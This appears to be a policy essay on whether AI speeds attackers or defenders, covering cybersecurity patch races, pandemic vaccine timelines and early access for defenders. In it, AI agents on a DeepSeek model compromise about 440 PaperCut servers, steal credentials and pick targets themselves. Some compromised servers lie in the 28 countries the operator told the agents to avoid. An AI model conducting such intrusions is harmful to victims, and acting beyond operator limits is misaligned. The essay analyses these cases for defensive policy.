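An attacker who probably spoke Russian used hundreds of AI agents, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to compromise at least 440 PaperCut installations. These belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

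The first break-in came about four days after the advisory, but just under four hours after the attacker started work. Nearly all the delay therefore passed before this attacker had started. Even if AI had cut the work from four hours to four minutes, the first victim would have had almost as long to install the patch. An organisation that patched within four days was safe from the whole campaign. By comparison, the first known attempt against Heartbleed in 2014 came within a day of disclosure, because that exploit was simple enough for people to write quickly.

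AI's larger contribution was probably to scale. The attackers broke into seventy-eight organisations in the first hour of the main campaign, far more than a small group of people could have managed by hand. Ordinary programs could already attack many machines at once, as the scripts of the 1990s did, but the AI agents also adapted to different victims and repaired a fault in their own tool during the campaign.

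Breaking into the print server was much easier than taking over a victim's network. The attacker took login details from 280 of the 440 installations but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of the identified victims. That low share may make the victims look more resilient than they were, because the attacker had not yet followed up on all the others. Gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes. A firewall run by Cloudflare stopped the attack on at least one intended victim.

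### Choosing targets

The PaperCut attacker found possible victims in about half an hour, and the list grew to roughly a thousand addresses within two hours. Scanning the internet was already fast before AI, but AI may change how attackers choose what to attack. University of Texas RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that received a single instruction from a person and then selected its own targets. When one product seemed to offer too few victims, the agent compared others by how widely they were used. Ordinary, careful configuration of the targeted machines stopped the agent.

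Delegating the choice also makes the attacker's control less reliable. The PaperCut attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil. But 20 of the 440 compromised installations were in countries on that list, according to GreyNoise's count of victims by country.

The attack tools of late 2026 are also easy to notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that attackers are giving up stealth for speed and leaving recognisable traces, which Google has used to write detection rules. But this helps an organisation only if a person or program is watching and can respond within minutes. Google expects the tools to become stealthier and predicts sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of November 2026. That forecast suggests that Google considers exploit_agent fairly simple.

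### Google's counts for 2026

The number of exploited vulnerabilities has risen, as we would expect if AI helps attackers. GTIG recorded 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The table gives monthly averages, and its last row is the first row minus the second.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
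| Others, mainly n-days | 2.6 | 6.6 |

If the first two rows cover the same set of flaws, zero-days rose by over a third while the other flaws more than doubled. This fits what AI seems to be good at, but in a paper quoted in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), Google says only that attackers may be finding AI more useful for exploiting known flaws than for discovering new ones.

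The rise in zero-days is weaker evidence than it looks, because August 2026 accounts for more than half of it. Some reports compare that month's peak of 22 zero-days with the monthly average of 8 for all of 2025. The first eight months of 2026 averaged 11 a month, or about 88 in total, and the seven months before August averaged only about 9.4.

One month can be exceptional for reasons unrelated to AI. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that software makers' release schedules and bursts of activity by attackers can move monthly figures. A single operation can also add three zero-days to the count, since SecurityWeek notes that many attacks on phones in 2025 combined three or more flaws. Google's yearly totals already varied, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The rate for early 2026 is above that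 range even without August, so something may well have changed, but these totals are not enough to identify the cause.

The zero-day count can also rise because developers take longer to release patches or because investigators get better at noticing attacks, even if no attacker uses AI.

Exploitation may also have risen because there were more flaws to exploit. Google's figure of one exploited flaw in 431 implies about 61,000 disclosures in the first eight months of 2026, or 7,600 a month. Qualys counted 48,172 disclosures in 2025, so the monthly rate grew by a factor of about 1.9, while exploited flaws per month grew by a factor of about 1.7. The share exploited was roughly 0.26% in 2025 and 0.23% in 2026. The 2026 share will probably rise as attackers exploit more of that year's flaws, and automatic numbering inflates the disclosure totals. Still, if defenders' use of AI produced many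 of the new disclosures, AI could have increased exploitation without making any attacker faster.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam sees two possible explanations for why zero-days have risen only slightly. Either AI is not yet good enough at finding important unknown flaws, or attackers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely because so many defenders are also searching with AI. It still deserves some weight, because these counts would miss a zero-day that a state was saving for a crisis.

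Comparing kinds of software would test AI's effect better than monthly totals, which can't show differences between them. If AI is good at using patches to work out the flaws they fix, the time from patch to first attack should have fallen more for programs whose patches anyone can read than for programs whose makers hide the details.

### Who suffers from faster exploits

An exploit that arrives two days earlier makes a large difference to an owner who would have patched within those two days, and a small one to an owner who takes a month. Suppose that the number of unpatched machines halves every $m$ days, and that attackers have an exploit from day $e$ after the patch. The average exposure per machine, in days, is then

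$$\int_e^\infty 2^{-t/m}\,dt = \frac{m}{\ln 2}\,2^{-e/m}$$

The next table applies this to the Drupal test, using the estimated time of two days without AI and the measured time of 51 minutes with it. The slower owner's half-life of 9 days matches the median that Qualys found for individual machines, while the faster owner is hypothetical.

| Unpatched machines halve every | Exposure with an exploit after 2 days | Exposure with an exploit after 51 minutes |
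|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.05 days | 0.69 days |
| 9 days | 11.1 days | 12.9 days |

The fast owner's exposure rises about fifteenfold, because patching within two days used to give almost complete protection. The slow owner's exposure rises by only 16%. In practice, patching slows down over time, so the slow owner's exposure is probably longer than calculated and the proportional increase even smaller.

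Owners who patch slowly are still in more danger overall than those who patch quickly, but the main risk AI adds for them is that more attackers will turn up during the weeks when their machines are open anyway. In the harm integral, faster exploits lengthen the window of exposure, and easier attacks raise the rate of harm within it.

### Writing and testing patches

AI can also write patches quickly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help on widely used open-source software, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They took about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, close to the time Miggo's team needed for its exploit. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied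 patches for 11 of them.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. With up to three attempts, the best agents patched 90% of the flaws after receiving a description of them, and exploited between a third and a half. They seldom found a flaw without help, though models released since are much better at that.

The advantage sometimes lies with the exploit. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm tested agents in *EVMbench* (2026) on flaws in programs that hold money on a blockchain. The best agent succeeded at about 72% of the exploitation tasks but did worse at patching, where it had to remove the flaw and keep everything else in the program working. No set of tests covers all the behaviour that users rely on, whereas an exploit only has to succeed once, and in this setting success is easy to check by whether the money moved.

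This makes errors harder to count for patches than for exploits. A patch can pass every available test and still leave another route to the same flaw or break an untested feature. The success rates above are therefore upper limits on the share of patches that an owner could safely install without review. AI can help write more tests, but there is little evidence on whether this shortens the total time careful organisations spend on testing.

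### Trials of attack against defence

Testing patching and exploitation separately does not show which side would win if both had AI. In *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested the two together. Two teams of AI agents met in 23 contests, in which each team defended its own machine while attacking the other's. This gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

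| What counted as success | Rate | Attempts out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: gaining initial access | 28.3% | 13 |
| Defence: patching a flaw | 54.3% | 25 |
| Defence: patching while keeping the service available | 23.9% | 11 |
| Defence: also preventing every intrusion | 15.2% | 7 |

On the simplest criterion, defenders did about twice as well as attackers, and the difference was statistically significant. It disappeared when a successful defence also had to keep the service running. More than half of the patches that met the simplest criterion failed this condition. An organisation can always prevent attacks on a service by switching it off, so the stricter criterion is closer to what a real defender needs.

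The difference between the two sides was not significant, but the trials were too small to rule out a modest advantage for either. By a rough calculation, with 46 attempts each, defenders could have been anywhere from about 14 percentage points ahead to about 22 points behind.

The contest also gave defenders an advantage that most real defenders lack, because their agents controlled the machine and could install a patch at once. For most organisations, installation is the slowest part of patching.

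### Release and installation

Some software makers now release patches more often. Brinqa reports that Adobe has moved to two scheduled releases a month. Finished patches therefore wait less time for publication, but customers have to test and install them more often. The total delay before a patch is installed falls only if customers can keep up.

Cloud services avoid most of this problem. Their operators can fix a flaw on their own servers, so customers have nothing to install and attackers have no public patch to study. An agent that writes patches faster therefore protects a cloud service's users almost immediately. PaperCut sells both a cloud version and versions that customers run themselves, and the campaign of August and September 2026 targeted the self-run versions.

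There is no good evidence yet that AI has shortened the time owners take to install patches on software they run themselves. The median time to repair exploited flaws, as reported by Verizon, rose in 2025. Later figures could look better, particularly for laptops and phones that update automatically. But in Goldman's example, a company takes four days to test and deploy a patch, and that delay would change little if the developer had written the patch in an hour. He recommends a mitigation in the meantime, which a company might manage within four hours.

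### The dispute over the net effect

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) considers "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. People who expect AI to favour defence often have well-run organisations in mind. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

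They start from the fact that criminals leave many such organisations alone. There are more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and most stages of an attack take human work, so attackers pick the victims most likely to pay. A company can therefore often spend little on security without being attacked. If AI replaces much of the human work, attacks on less profitable victims become worthwhile. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of yielding $20,000, an expected return of $1,000. It isn't worthwhile if it costs the attacker $5,000, but it becomes worthwhile if AI cuts that cost to $200, even if the company's defences stay the same.

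Murphy and Stone add that attackers will have exploits earlier, so an organisation that catches up with today's best defenders will still be too slow. They expect slow organisations to invest more only after suffering serious damage, since companies have tended to raise spending after a successful attack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly warns in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that attackers may use new AI capabilities before slower defenders adapt.

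The victims of the PaperCut campaign partly fit this argument. Of the 440 installations, 204 were in education, and others belonged to libraries, charities and religious bodies, which are rarely the most lucrative targets. But GreyNoise thinks the large share of schools mainly reflects who buys PaperCut. The attacker's intentions are also unclear, since the campaign could have been meant to collect access to sell.

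Attackers still have costs too. Google considers the price of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers to criminals' use of AI. Some criminals avoid paying by stealing access to other people's accounts, and the PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model. These costs will probably keep falling, but for now they limit how many small victims are worth attacking.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to eventually become harder to exploit than ever, once developers build AI into how they write software. He is a senior Google executive with an interest in selling AI security products, but he also warns that the transition will be dangerous. Murphy and Stone partly agree with him. They think AI agents at companies such as Google may soon check all the software those companies depend on before anyone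 uses it, and they mention a flaw in the SQLite database that Google's AI found before the code reached users.

These forecasts are compatible if they apply to different organisations or different dates. They differ mainly on how much of the benefit reaches organisations that do nothing themselves. Some of it will, through cloud services, automatic updates and better code from suppliers. Murphy and Stone reply that many organisations also run in-house software and unusual combinations of systems, which no supplier will fix for them. Old equipment also stays in use for years after safer products become available. The evidence for near-term risk to these organisations is currently stronger than the evidence for long-run gain, because attackers have already used AI against hundreds of them, while the safer code is still mostly a prediction.

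The table gives the state of each stage in late 2026. "Unchanged" means that the available data show no improvement.

| Stage | Effect of AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find an unknown flaw | Unknown | One reported AI-developed exploit, probably hampered by errors; a modest rise in zero-days with several possible causes |
| Attackers find the flaw behind a patch | Faster | The Drupal test and exploit_agent |
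| Attackers build an exploit | Faster | 51 minutes for Drupal; under four hours from starting work to a first PaperCut victim |
| Attackers choose targets | Faster | A first target list in about half an hour; an agent that chose its own targets |
| Defenders find a flaw | Faster | Record numbers of fixes as software makers adopt AI |
| Defenders write a patch | Faster | About 45 minutes on average in DARPA's contest, though some patches fail or break the service |
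| Defenders test a patch | Unknown | Little evidence on total testing time |
| Defenders release a patch | Unknown | More frequent releases at some companies, but no measured overall delay |
| Owners install a patch | Unchanged | A median of 43 days in 2025, up from 32 |

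## Pathogens that spread before countermeasures are ready

Patching a server twenty days late usually adds twenty days of exposure, but responding to an epidemic twenty days late may lead to sixteen times as many infections, because each infected person can infect others. In the harm integral, the harm rate therefore rises with the harm already done. Vaccines also take much longer to arrive than software patches. Even the first COVID-19 vaccine, which was developed exceptionally fast, took eleven months.

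### How delay multiplies infections

If infections double every $d$ days, a delay of $L$ days multiplies their number by

$$2^{L/d}$$

If infections double every 5 days, their number grows 16-fold (2⁴) during a 20-day delay before countermeasures are ready, and about 2.6-fold during a one-week delay. If people reduce their contacts so that infections double only every 10 days, the number grows 4-fold in 20 days. Halving the growth rate therefore helps as much as halving the delay.

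The whole outbreak also ends up about 16 times as large if the late response stops the spread completely. If the response only slows the spread and most people catch the disease either way, the final totals may differ much less.

An epidemic cannot grow exponentially for long. At a doubling time of 5 days, one infection would become about 10²⁰ in eleven months, more than ten billion times the world's population. Growth slows as people become immune. If each infected person infects three others on average when nobody is immune, that number falls to one once two thirds of people are immune. People also avoid contact when they see others fall ill, governments impose restrictions, and many respiratory viruses spread less in some seasons.

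An Ebola outbreak in 2026 shows such a slowdown. Its cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had 515 confirmed cases by 6 June, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The table combines that count with a July count from Chironda's *Epidemic Coalition Focuses on Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026), later WHO counts of 5,794 in August and 8,728 in October, and the figure of just over 12,100 from CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

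| Period in 2026 | New confirmed cases per day | Doubling time of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June–10 July | 37 | 19 days |
| 10 July–26 August | 86 | 27 days |
| 26 August–6 October | 72 | 69 days |
| 6 October–30 November | 61 | 117 days |

Daily confirmed Ebola cases more than doubled by midsummer and then fell slowly, although no approved vaccine existed. Immunity can hardly explain the decline in a region of nearly 20 million people. Changes in behaviour and the work of health teams are more likely causes. Part of the decline may also not be real, since confirmed cases depend on testing. *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that new cases were still appearing among people who had not been monitored as contacts of patients.

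Delay made less difference as the growth rate fell. Twenty more days without control roughly doubled the total in June but added only about 10% in November. The virus also reached Uganda, which had only about 20 cases and controlled them without a vaccine. Health authorities there found no new cases for at least a month after 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

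### Where the time went for COVID-19

Defenders' adaptation lag against a new pathogen has seven stages. Someone has to notice an unusual illness (detection) and find its cause (identification). Developers then design a vaccine and test it, regulators authorise it, factories produce it, and health workers deliver it. Some of these stages can overlap. The table gives the number of days since the publication of the virus's genome, its full genetic sequence.

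| Stage | Event | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Authorities in Wuhan report a cluster of unexplained pneumonia | 31 December 2019 | −11 |
| Identification | The genome becomes public | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Design | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle on a vaccine design | 13 January | 2 |
| Trials | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March | 65 |
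| Trials | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech start their large efficacy trials | 27 July | 198 |
| Trials | Pfizer and BioNTech announce the first efficacy result | 9 November | 303 |
| Authorisation | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December | 326 |
| Delivery | Britain gives the first dose outside a trial | 8 December | 332 |
| Delivery | More than 90 countries have vaccinated less than 40% of their people | End of 2021 | 720 |

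Manufacturing has no row in the table because it ran alongside the trials. Companies started making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments ordered them in advance. If they had waited, production would have added months after authorisation.

Human trials took 238 of the 332 days before the first delivery, or 72%, counting from Moderna's first volunteer to Pfizer's result. That count combines two vaccines, but Pfizer and BioNTech's own trials took 200 days, or 60%. Design took two days, and authorisation took about three weeks.

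Vaccine trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait for participants to fall ill. Early trials check safety and compare doses in small groups. An efficacy trial then compares how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people get the disease, which requires enough cases to detect a difference. Pfizer's first result was based on 94 cases among more than 43,000 participants. Researchers can get cases sooner by recruiting more people or working where the virus is spreading fast, but a better vaccine design does not speed this up.

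The table understates how long detection took, because the first known patients had fallen ill several weeks before 31 December. If infections were doubling every 5 days, a warning three weeks earlier would have come when there were about an eighteenth as many. Delivery took longer than all the earlier stages combined. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, attribute the missed coverage targets of 2021 to vaccine shortfalls. Using officially reported deaths, they estimate that vaccination, though it arrived after eleven months, still prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year.

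### What 100 days would have changed

The 100 Days Mission is a plan to have a vaccine against a new pathogen available within 100 days of the threat being recognised. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed it in 2021. The G7 and G20 support it, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks progress. The wider version also covers tests and treatments. Supporters hope to save time by preparing vaccine designs for known virus families and setting up trial networks and factories before an outbreak.

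In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated what having vaccines within 100 days would have achieved. Their model tracks people as they move between states such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and includes vaccination and hospital care. They fitted it to excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They used this to estimate how many people each infected person would have infected, in each country and on each date, if nobody had been immune.

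A modelling study simulated the COVID-19 pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was published. In the simulation, each country started vaccinating 232 days earlier than it really did and then kept to its historical pace. With restrictions on daily life unchanged, this prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 (95% credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million). That is 57% of all excess deaths in the period, or an average of about 36,000 for each day gained.

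An earlier start to vaccination would have prevented about 4.8 million deaths in lower-middle-income countries, but only 1.33 million in high-income ones. Rich countries had already prevented most of the deaths they could, because many reached high coverage before they lifted restrictions. Several poorer countries had vaccinated few people when the delta variant caused a large wave in 2021, so starting even a few months earlier would have protected far more of them in time.

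Barnsley and colleagues also modelled two improvements in supply. With more manufacturing, every country could start vaccinating on 20 April and never run short of doses. With stronger health systems and fairer distribution, every country would reach 40% coverage in the first year. Because governments might have lifted restrictions sooner once they had vaccines, the model includes both a slow and a fast lifting of restrictions.

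| Restrictions | Deaths prevented by the faster vaccine alone | With better manufacturing and health systems too |
|---|---|---|
| As in history | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Lifted over about six months after older people are vaccinated | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
| Lifted over two months after a coverage target | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

Better manufacturing and health systems would save 32% more lives than the faster vaccine alone if restrictions stayed as they were, and 60% more if governments lifted them fast. Barnsley and colleagues consider the 11.01 million figure unrealistic because governments with that much vaccine would probably have relaxed restrictions. In the scenario where governments lift restrictions fastest, the faster vaccine alone still saves 5.76 million lives and spares each country an average of 70 days of restrictions.

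Even the basic scenario assumes that factories could have produced every dose 232 days earlier, allowing countries to vaccinate at their historical pace from April 2020. If a vaccine had passed its trials by day 100 but factories had not been ready to make it, it would have saved fewer people than the table suggests.

People's behaviour and the virus's evolution add more uncertainty. People who expected a vaccine within weeks might have followed restrictions more carefully, or less. Early mass vaccination might have slowed the appearance of new variants, or favoured variants that escape immunity. The credible interval covers uncertainty inside the model but not these possibilities, so the true range is wider. CEPI funded the study, although Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it. I trust the finding that millions of lives were at stake much more than the exact estimate.

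### Progress, and the test of 2026

Progress towards the target has been uneven. CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* quotes the secretariat's report of January 2025, which found "encouraging progress" but much work still to do. According to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), the next report, a year later, concluded that the target was still out of reach in many areas. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) shows that research funding had fallen for most pathogens and that most candidate products were stuck at Phase 1, the first stage of human trials; treatments were in the worst position.

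Health authorities in the DRC received an alert about a deadly illness on 5 May 2026, but a laboratory did not identify it as Bundibugyo virus until 15 May. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, according to The ICIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda global emergency* (2026).

The response to the Bundibugyo emergency was fast by past standards. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland (2026) count 12 days from the first report to the declaration of an international emergency, compared with 138 in the West African epidemic of 2014. CEPI, where both of them work, signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. On 24 July, 80 days after the first report, the first volunteer received a vaccine that the University of Oxford had developed for this virus.

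Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026) reported on 13 July that the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses within two weeks, before human testing began. But the first participant in the efficacy trial did not receive the Oxford vaccine until 30 November, day 209. In the meantime, confirmed cases in the DRC had risen from about 1,800 to over 12,100.

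| | COVID-19 (Moderna) | Bundibugyo (Oxford) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock to first human dose | 65 days from the genome | 80 days from the first report |
| First human dose to start of efficacy testing | 133 days | 129 days |

The time between the first human dose and efficacy testing was almost the same in both emergencies, six years apart. Two cases are too few to show a fixed limit, and the causes of the delay differed. Bundibugyo researchers had to work in a region with over 100 armed groups. In mid-October, they were still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The United States had also lost a government research division that had helped run the 2014 Ebola vaccine trials. In WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026), one of its former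 leaders said the division would have launched an emergency research response by early June, though she thought the international effort was going well without it.

Nobody knew whether the vaccine protected people, so using the stored doses in July might not have prevented the later cases. The trial vaccinates contacts of confirmed patients because these contacts are more likely than other people to fall ill, which should show sooner whether the vaccine works. This method works less well when health workers do not know who the contacts are. If the vaccine succeeds, its makers will still need authorisation, agreements about who pays for any injuries, and more doses for a mass campaign, since 620,000 would cover only about 3% of the region's population.

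Bundibugyo virus was already known, and the DRC had an outbreak of it in 2012. But it had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026, so developers had focused on the more common Ebola virus.

### Defences that do not wait for a vaccine

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues that even a vaccine ready within 100 days could be too late. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) gives the example of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of being sequenced. A pathogen deliberately released in several airports could spread even faster.

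The strength of this objection depends on how quickly infections double. If they double every 5 days, they double 20 times in 100 days, which multiplies them by about a million if nothing slows the spread. If they double every 19 days, as they did in the DRC in June, they multiply by about 38 over the same period. A 100-day vaccine would therefore be much more useful against an Ebola outbreak than against a virus like omicron.

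Esvelt's proposal has three parts. *Delay* means restricting access to the information and materials needed to cause a pandemic, for example by having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. *Detect* means finding a new pathogen early. *Defend* means using equipment and buildings to prevent infection. Delay is useful mainly because it gives governments time to build detection and defence.

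Protective equipment and clean air can protect people before a vaccine is ready because they do not depend on knowing the pathogen. A vaccine has to match its target, so developers can't finish it until they have the pathogen's genome. A respirator filters out particles whatever virus they carry, so factories can produce respirators years ahead, and governments can test and store them. Once an outbreak starts, the remaining lag is the time it takes to detect it and distribute the equipment.

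Partial protection can also be effective. Suppose that each infected person infects three others, on average 5 days later. If immunity did not slow the spread, one infection would lead to about 3.5 billion new infections in the 20th generation, about 100 days later. If masks and clean air block half of all transmission, each person infects 1.5 others, and the 20th generation has about 3,300 infections. If they block 70%, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. These measures can therefore keep an epidemic small until a vaccine arrives, or end it without one.

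Esvelt wants the best protective equipment to go first to the people who keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare running, about a tenth of the US population by his estimate. This is meant to prevent a severe epidemic from causing society to collapse, which could kill many people the virus never infected. It would not stop the virus from spreading among the rest of the population. The equipment would have to be comfortable enough to wear all day and keep working when people wear it badly. He thinks this needs no scientific breakthrough, but such equipment did not yet exist in 2022.

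For buildings, Esvelt favours better ventilation and ultraviolet light at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, which kills airborne viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90% of them, and one American safety body allowed skin exposure of up to 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. There is good evidence that the light kills germs, but when Esvelt wrote, few long-term safety studies existed and nobody had tested how much the lamps reduce transmission among people, so their effect on an epidemic is still a prediction. Existing lamps cost $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square metres, and he expected that lamps alone would fail against a virus as contagious as measles.

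*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from his group, recommends fast medical research alongside equipment and healthier buildings. Slowing the spread with equipment and healthier buildings makes a vaccine that arrives on day 200 or 300 more valuable.

### A pathogen that nobody notices

Most pandemic plans assume that the response begins when doctors see unusual patients. This can fail with a virus like HIV, because infected people usually feel well for years while they can pass it on. Most of the defensive lag may then pass before anyone knows of the threat, and stockpiled respirators do not help during that time because nobody has a reason to wear them.

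A hypothetical outbreak shows the difference early detection makes. If infections double every two months and the first clear illnesses appear after three years, each original infection has become about 262,000 by then. After one year, it would have become only 64. Detecting the spread at that point, two years earlier, would avoid twelve doublings, whereas developing a vaccine in 100 days instead of 300 would avoid a little over three.

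Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater from airports and aircraft. A computer then searches for fragments that become exponentially more common, as those of any spreading pathogen must for a time. Ordinary tests look for a pathogen chosen in advance, whereas this untargeted sequencing works without a known genome or sick patients.

Untargeted sequencing is less sensitive than a targeted test, because the new pathogen may supply only a tiny share of the genetic material in a sample. Many people may therefore be infected before sequencing detects it, though comparing several airports helps. Esvelt estimates that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost under a billion dollars a year, and a basic worldwide version tens of millions. Once sequencing detects a pathogen, laboratories can make a targeted test for it and map how far the pathogen has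 spread.

Ventilation systems and germicidal lamps that run every day reduce the spread of airborne pathogens, including those nobody has detected yet. They would do nothing against a pathogen that spreads through sex and blood, as HIV does, so early detection matters most for pathogens of that kind.

### AI and the attacker

AI might increase the number of people able to misuse biology by giving beginners the help they would otherwise get from an experienced colleague. The best public test of this is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind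 and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

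These results make a very large effect in that setting unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not prove that AI gave no help. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that practical skills were easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

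The trial ran from June to August 2025, so its models were more than a year old by late 2026. GPT-5 became available only partway through. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out some difficulties an attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and may gain more from AI than beginners do. No comparable public trial appears to have used 2026 models.

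### AI and the defender

AI can speed up vaccine design, but design was already the shortest stage. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that developers could design a vaccine of the type used against COVID-19 within 24 hours of sequencing a virus. If AI had cut Moderna's two-day design time to zero and the length of every other stage had been unchanged, the first vaccination would have come on day 330 instead of day 332.

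Designing better vaccines and treatments could matter more than designing them faster. Decades of work have not produced an effective HIV vaccine, and the obstacle is finding a design that works at all. There is some laboratory evidence that AI can help with this kind of problem. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes how a team of AI agents, guided by a human researcher, designed 92 nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies. Two bound better to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus while still binding well to the original. But binding in a test tube is an early step, and many molecules that pass it fail in animals or people.

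Software has also helped with detection, though only slightly so far. HealthMap, which scans online reports automatically, sent an alert about the Wuhan pneumonia on 30 December 2019, a day before the city's public announcement. People at the reporting network ProMED issued a more detailed warning the same night. Both alerts relied on local doctors having already noticed something unusual. AI could do more by searching genetic sequences from wastewater for unfamiliar patterns, but only if somebody collects and sequences the samples.

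Larger time savings would have to come from trials. Halving the time from the genome to Moderna's first human dose would have saved about 32 days, whereas the efficacy trial took 105 days to give a result. Researchers could avoid much of that wait if a blood test within weeks of vaccination reliably showed who was protected. Barnsley and colleagues include faster identification of such markers of protection among the things the 100 Days Mission needs, and AI may help to find them. But identifying them requires data on which vaccinated people later fell ill, and those data would not exist at first for a completely new kind of virus.

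Manufacturing delays the response to a regional outbreak less than it used to, as the 620,000 unused doses in July 2026 showed. But a pandemic would require billions of doses, and AI cannot quickly make up for missing factories, refrigerators or health workers. There is still little public evidence that AI has shortened human trials or delivery, which together took up most of the response time for COVID-19.

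## Giving defenders access to new capabilities first

If an AI model would help both attackers and defenders, its developer can let defenders use it first. This gives defenders a temporary advantage, which they can use to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The value of the head start depends on how long attackers have to wait for similar tools and how much defenders fix in the meantime.

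### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a dangerous capability is first seen in the most capable AI models and when it becomes widely available. She argues that society should use this time to prepare, because it cannot keep a capability scarce for long.

Training the best model costs more each year, but matching an existing model's performance gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The computing power to train it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at this rate, a capability that first cost $100 million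 would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting makes it start earlier, and delaying the release of openly available models makes it end later. Suppose an open equivalent appears six months after a new frontier model. If developers foresee the capability three months before they finish the model, defenders have nine months to prepare. Delaying the open release by two months would give them eleven months.

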